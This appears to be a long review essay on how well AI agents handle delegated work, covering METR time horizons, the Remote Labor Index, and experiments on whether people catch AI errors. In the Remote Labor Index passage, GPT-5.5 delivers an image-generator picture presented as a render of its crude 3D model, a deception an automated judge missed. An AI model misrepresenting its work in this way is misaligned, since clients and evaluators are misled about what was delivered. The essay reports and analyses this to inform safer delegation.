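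Automatic checks don't always help either. *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, a November 2026 analysis of AI agents, reports what happened when a separate checker, Jev, could reject an agent's answer and send it back for revision. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. The success rate of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 87.9% to 81.1%, and the other four models also did worse. Jev rightly rejected one answer because a cell contained a formula where the task required a value, but it wrongly rejected another because some cells were blank, as they were supposed to be. A checker with a given error rate does more harm when most of the answers it sees are right.

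The study's other big limitation is its age. Its newest models date from about March 2026, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for later ones. Scores were rising fast, from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 only 16 months later for GPT 5.4. The best models of December 2026 would probably beat 80.9, perhaps by a lot. I expect how concentrated the damage is to change less than the total, because critical failures accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss in both the weakest model and the strongest.

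### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, approaches job length from the other direction. It fixes a success rate and estimates how long a task can be before a model drops below it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs for it, however long the model takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

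$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how capable the model is and $\beta$ how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

A higher required success rate always gives a shorter horizon, and the curve determines how much shorter. Writing $t_q$ for the horizon at success rate $q$,

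$$\frac{t_{0.5}}{t_q} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{c}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}.$$

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is about 5.5, which makes $c$ about 1.23. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

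METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure therefore only illustrates how steeply the curve falls, but that steepness matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. A programmer who can run a set of tests and discard a bad attempt may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time. Someone who can't tell good work from bad needs a much higher success rate, so they can use the same model only for much shorter tasks.

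The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If GPT-5's ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, or one working day.

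The ratio may well have changed, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls inside that range, where a slight change in success rate can move the horizon a long way. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

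Individual models' horizons are also sensitive to other choices. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

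A horizon is an average over tasks of the same length, so it can hide groups of tasks the model fails, just as a headline score can. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model's two-hour horizon is no help to a user whose work resembles the second group.

METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were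 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons for real work inside AI companies seem to be much shorter than METR-style estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a different index, and the companies may not define a task as METR does, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by definitions alone.

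### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 domains, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three people then compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the majority judge the agent's work at least as good.

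When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

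An architect would want the rate for architecture projects alone. The mid-2026 results give one rate per model for all 23 domains, with a few projects as illustrations. A breakdown by domain would be useful but imprecise, because 240 projects average only about ten per domain. If a model succeeded on four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Comparing a few broad groups of domains would be more informative.

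Sorting the projects by length doesn't reveal the weak areas. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Nguyen and Fithian mention similar findings from METR's work on video understanding and from research on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human completion time is a good guide to how hard a task is for models in software, but not in much other work, so a time horizon measured on software is little help in judging how long a job an architect can safely delegate.

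Some evidence suggests that the weak areas will catch up. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI systems mostly improve broadly and continuously, and seldom by sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If so, a rising average is a reasonable sign that a model is improving on most kinds of work, though it doesn't show whether the model is good enough yet for a particular user's work.

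Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its overall capabilities index. Epoch AI is one small employer with demanding work, but a buyer could run the same kind of test.

One Remote Labor Index project shows how a failure can escape notice. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and a good-looking picture, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects,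 while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

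## Do people catch the errors on hard cases?

A client who looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture could not have noticed the problem. Errors like this might go unnoticed mostly on work people find hard to do themselves. If so, testers could measure human difficulty, meaning how likely people are to fail a case or to expect to fail it, and use it to estimate how well people can check the AI's work.

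But a case can be hard to solve and easy to check. The letters "elmtweoascnednkg" rearrange into a single English word, which few people could find unaided, but anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" by crossing off the letters. Naming the largest city within 39 km of Akil, an obscure town, is hard both to do and to check. Few people know the answer, and without a map a plausible wrong answer looks as good as the right one. Other cases are easy to do and hard to check, such as the lease that the tenant could have read herself.

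AI models show a similar split. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems. On nearly all the problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would be accurate on exactly the steps it had got right. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems made AI checkers worse at recognising right answers but had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones.

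For people, it helps to separate two quantities. Let $e$ be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong and $m$ the share of those wrong outputs that people accept. The rate of undetected errors is then

$$u = e \times m.$$

Undetected errors can be more common on hard cases even if people catch errors equally well on easy and hard ones. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and people accept half of its wrong answers on both. Then 5% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones end in an undetected error. If people catch a smaller share of the errors on hard cases, the gap is wider.

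### Five kinds of task, from easy to hard

The Akil question and the anagram come from the best-known study of the subject, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The study tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task.

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty | Example, with its difficulty |
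| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the given city is | Within 39 km of Akil (99.9) |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings | Speed of light in moving glass (72) |
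| Transforms | Reformat or edit information | Length of the text and how much of it must change | Extract the domain from an email address (39) |

The difficulty scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. It comes from the first of two human studies, in which participants attempted some of the tasks and rated how hard they were. For each of four tasks, Zhou and colleagues picked the measurable feature that best matched people's expectations of difficulty, then fitted a curve to convert it to the 0 to 100 scale. For science, they already had human ratings of each question.

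They put every question to the models in 15 different wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an evasion or text that doesn't address the question. Accuracy scores count avoidant and incorrect answers the same way, but the difference matters to users because they may act on a wrong answer, whereas they know to look elsewhere if they don't get one.

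In the second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The dangerous outcome was a participant marking an incorrect output as correct.

The models made more errors as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to when to be suspicious. However, the models didn't become correspondingly more likely to avoid answering, and participants didn't become more likely to reject the outputs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people could recognise hard questions but failed to use that knowledge. In the formula, $e$ rose with difficulty, and people's behaviour didn't offset the increase.

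Newer models made this worse in one respect. Early models often gave no usable answer, but later ones, trained to follow instructions, usually gave a plausible answer whether or not it was right. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty where a model rarely erred or people reliably noticed when it did. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and they attribute both to the ease of checking. On the other tasks, even the easy questions didn't meet this standard, partly because the models still got some of them wrong. Anagrams are the most informative exception because they stay easy to check as they get longer, and people kept catching errors at difficulties where they missed them on other tasks.

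The models tested are now out of date. The newest dated from 2023, and none used external tools or the long step-by-step reasoning that is now standard. A current model can add two 100-digit numbers by running a line of code. The participants were also mostly non-experts, who were unlikely to spot a mistake in graduate-level chemistry, and the difficulty scale reflects their expectations rather than a chemist's.

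Better models also limit how many errors can go undetected. If a model's error rate on some kind of case falls from 20% to 2%, at most 2% of those cases can end in an undetected error, even if people stop checking altogether. How close the actual rate comes to 2% depends on $m$, which more recent experiments have measured.

### How often do people accept wrong answers now?

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied questions that are hard both to answer and to check. In five experiments, 3,132 participants each got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time.

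In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. When the experiment was repeated, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the second main experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so anyone who thought they had less than an even chance of being right should have declined. Participants with AI were right only 17% of the time but declined just 2% of the time. They believed the AI, and their confidence averaged 73.5, so answering was reasonable given that belief. In a later experiment, reminders of the money before every question raised the share of questions declined with AI from 2% to 8%. People who had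 the same reminders but no AI declined 41%.

These figures don't measure how often current systems are wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash got many of the film questions right, though all three failed on the hardest one. All the questions were difficult, so the experiments can't show whether people would have resisted wrong advice better on easy ones.

Other work suggests that some people would. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly controlled. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so whether the advice was correct made only a small difference. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people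 with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, resisted wrong advice more. These people presumably found the puzzles easier.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a visual puzzle task. Its 27 participants answered first, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. Their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence. People therefore deferred most when they felt least sure, which is sensible if the AI is better than they are but can add errors where it isn't.

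People can miss an AI system's errors even when they feel sure of their answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants were right 67% of the time when an AI system gave the right answer and 25% of the time when it gave a wrong one. They spent less time on the questions it got wrong (62.5 seconds against 70.7) and were slightly more confident about them. The paper suggests that participants' own intuitions may have been wrong on those questions. If so, people can miss errors on questions that feel easy, because the system's wrong answer matches their intuition.

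### Errors that show and errors that don't

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how visible errors were while keeping the kind of work the same. It asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or because they misread evidence of it.

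In interviews beforehand, 12 regular AI users described how this happens. One checked a system's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while. Another said a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Such reminders become rarer as models improve, so $m$ could rise as $e$ falls.

In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 developers said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and only 25% said they read every line before running it. These answers rely on memory and don't show how often developers miss such bugs, but doing so is evidently a normal part of the job.

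Omissions are also hard to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 participants one image, a description of a social situation, and an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. In some versions, they had removed an essential step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains with no error, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses.

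Confident wording cut participants' odds of flagging an error by nearly 40%. Their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so asking them about trust wouldn't have revealed the effect. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common type of error in reasoning that models had produced naturally.

### Does expertise help?

The clearest comparison of people with different levels of experience used a simulated AI system and predates current models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

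| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half the ratings wrong.

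Experts do better in some other settings. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists gave that same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. Some would have reached it without help, so the share who were misled is smaller.

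In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Catching an error often had no further effect. After seeing the AI's ratings, the experts could revise their own earlier ones, and they changed 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

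AI's errors can mislead even doctors who have been trained to use it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

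*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when an output is harder to confirm independently. The second finding is more direct evidence that $m$ rises where checkability is low. Expertise probably helps because an expert has more ways to confirm an answer.

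The error rates in all these experiments are far higher than a good current system's, so attentive participants have more reason to be suspicious than they would in practice. But participants also have less at stake than a doctor with a real patient, and often can't consult a colleague or look anything up. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

One trial in real clinics is mildly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier told the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial didn't test what happens when the chatbot is wrong, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors.

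### Explanations, confidence displays and forced checks

Whether explanations help people catch errors depends on the task, though they ought to help, since a flawed argument gives readers something to object to. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of support.

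| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people both to follow its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Correcting an answer means choosing the right option, so people who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong one don't count. Only the group that saw the explanations scored above 60%, the score anyone would have got by copying the AI every time.

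Explanations didn't help people solve visual puzzles. The 27 participants who answered in stages raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence had risen. In a separate test with 20 people per group, people shown AI-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people shown probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. Readers can check a verbal argument against the passage it discusses, but checking a description of a pattern against a grid of shapes may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the task may not be the only reason they didn't help.

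How an AI explains its answer can matter more than whether it explains it. Spitzer and colleagues gave some radiologists a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who instead saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis adopted it 30% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

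Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping them recognise errors. But radiologists who saw only the diagnosis adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning, which doesn't support that explanation. The advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to have come mainly from radiologists being more willing to follow correct advice, and partly from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 was also wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

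Warnings about particular answers look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious errors, planted deliberately. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

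The ratings were averages from three AI models of different families. A traffic light based on such ratings works as a warning only if the models can spot the error, and they may find a planted error easier to spot than a natural one. Three leading models from different companies all failed the hardest film question, and if the rating models miss the same errors, the light could show green for a wrong answer. The headline benchmark figure in the display is also a problem because it gives the same reassurance on every case.

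Sources also seem to help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely on AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them better at rejecting wrong answers. With a link to a map, anybody could check the answer to the Akil question in a minute. The same summary reports that designs which push users to deliberate first can reduce overreliance, though users like them less. But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that such designs can increase automation bias in some settings, and that physicians can develop "alert fatigue" and stop paying attention to the prompts.

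An alternative is to build review into the job at fixed points. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from start to finish. In 100 runs, the agents worked without human review. In another 100, ordinary fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Critical failures fell from 72% to 16%. Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each contributed.

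The experiment doesn't show how well people catch errors, because Zhu and colleagues didn't measure what the reviewers noticed, how long they spent or how often they disagreed. It suggests that a workflow can reduce undetected errors without making people better at checking, since fixed code lowers $e$ before a person sees the result. The improvement was smallest on the parts that required the most judgment. Even with human approval, expert assessors found the method for establishing cause and effect not credible in 35% of the runs, compared with the 16% that counted as critical failures.

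## Which cases do people hand over?

How often users get a wrong answer from a system depends on which cases they give it. The invented comparison of Systems A and B assumed that 40% of delegated cases were hard to check, whichever system people used. In practice, people decide what to delegate partly by what they think a system can do, so different systems may get different cases. A test that matches the work people give one model could therefore be a poor match for the work they give another.

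### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this into a formula. Let $t_f(x)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark gives each question a fixed weight $p(x)$, so the model's score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\, t_f(x).$$

When people choose the questions, the weights become $h(x \mid f)$, the share of question $x$ among everything people hand to model $f$. Performance in use is then

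$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t_f(x).$$

One model dominates another if it gets right every question the other gets right. The dominant model can never score lower under fixed weights, but it can when the weights depend on which questions people choose to give each model. If people give the dominant model only a question it gets wrong, and the other model only a question it gets right, the dominant model scores 0 and the other scores 1. Such questions always exist unless the dominant model is perfect or the other is always wrong.

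Nobody delegates that perversely, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. Vafa and colleagues also give an example of how it could plausibly happen. Two models can do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries both and concludes, correctly, that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and, wrongly, that the stronger one can do all three kinds of mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

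| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on a fixed test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions she hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model is less accurate in use, but it also gives her 100 more right answers. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, and if it does more, she is better off with the weaker one. Accuracy in use is still an average, and it doesn't measure how much work gets done.

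Choosing which cases to delegate can also work in the user's favour. In Gans's bridge example, someone who can't see the pylons and won't accept an average span above 6 metres stays off the bridge, because the average they would experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who can see the pylons crosses the 2-metre spans and avoids the 8-metre ones. An office that knew about System A's weakness could likewise keep the hard-to-check cases for its own staff. If it delegated equal numbers of routine and moderate cases, A would get 94% of them right and B 91.5%, so A would be the better choice. An office that delegated everything would do better with B. But the office that kept the hard-to-check cases would still have to do 40% of its work by hand, and that may be the work it most wanted help with.

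### What do people infer from one answer?

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people form these beliefs. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems meant to be difficult for language models.

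For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed fairly regular patterns. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey, and it predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether people would revise their estimate, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. In BERT's predictions, people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

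People's sensible inferences about what a model could do were often wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly work out which position Claire ended up playing in a football match, people became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical problem about Alice, but it got the second problem wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

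People seem to expect AI systems to resemble people. In a small additional test on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that participants predicted other people's answers better than they predicted language models' answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. The user in the calculus example makes the same mistake, since a person who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus.

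### Does false confidence grow with ability?

Vafa and colleagues next compared these beliefs with what eight models could actually do. Let $b$ be a person's estimated belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Their measure gives credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

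The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily wrong answers count relative to right ones. A user with weight $\alpha$ delegates a question only when her confidence reaches $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. Vafa and colleagues average the weighted results over pairs of questions and divide by the highest total possible for that model, so scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

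| Confidence needed to delegate | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models and Alpaca has the worst, but at 99% their positions are swapped. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in those models.

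The evidence for this is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, each score rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the results come without margins of error. On a second measure, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and became the worst only at 99%.

At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight in the scores falls on questions the model got wrong, and the division removes the effect of how many there were. The scores imply that people were about equally overconfident about both models' failures, giving GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it went on to fail and Alpaca about 61%. GPT-4 had fewer failures, so anyone who gave both models the same questions would still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The result would matter in practice only if people also gave GPT-4 many more questions that it couldn't answer. The survey didn't test this, because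 it didn't ask anyone to delegate.

The beliefs were BERT's estimates of how people would react to a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds. The models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones. The framework doesn't depend on any of this, but it is still unclear whether stronger models really do worse in use.

The closest recent experiment is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 US adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a real reward of 50 cents for each success.

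The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, but bids averaged 23 cents after those failures and 25 cents after failures on complex diagrams, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the two patterns were equally easy to notice, and that people may not mind a tool with odd weaknesses as long as they can tell what the weaknesses are.

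Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time should have valued an attempt at 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should have valued it at 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill rather than the tool's. Still, their willingness to use the tool followed its record only loosely.

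### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In the best-known experiment on people who misjudge what AI can do, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

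One assignment, about developing and launching a new product, was within GPT-4's abilities. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The researchers chose the other assignment to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend a strategy for a brand by combining spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed an essential point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction to prompting. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the recommendations nevertheless seemed of higher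 quality when consultants used AI.

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that the boundary wasn't obvious even to highly skilled workers. But the researchers assigned both tasks, so the experiment shows what happens when consultants use GPT-4 for the second one, not how often they would have chosen to. The introduction to prompting may have made matters worse by encouraging people to rely on GPT-4 more, though the experiment didn't establish the reason.

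We can learn little from the results about where today's models fail, because the researchers chose the task so that one model from 2023 would fail it. The design could still be useful with a current model. Testers would first find realistic tasks that the model gets wrong, then mix them with tasks it gets right and let people decide which to delegate.

### What usage logs can show

Logs of real use record what people choose to delegate. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million requests from other companies' software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude classified the data to protect users' privacy, so the figures are approximate.

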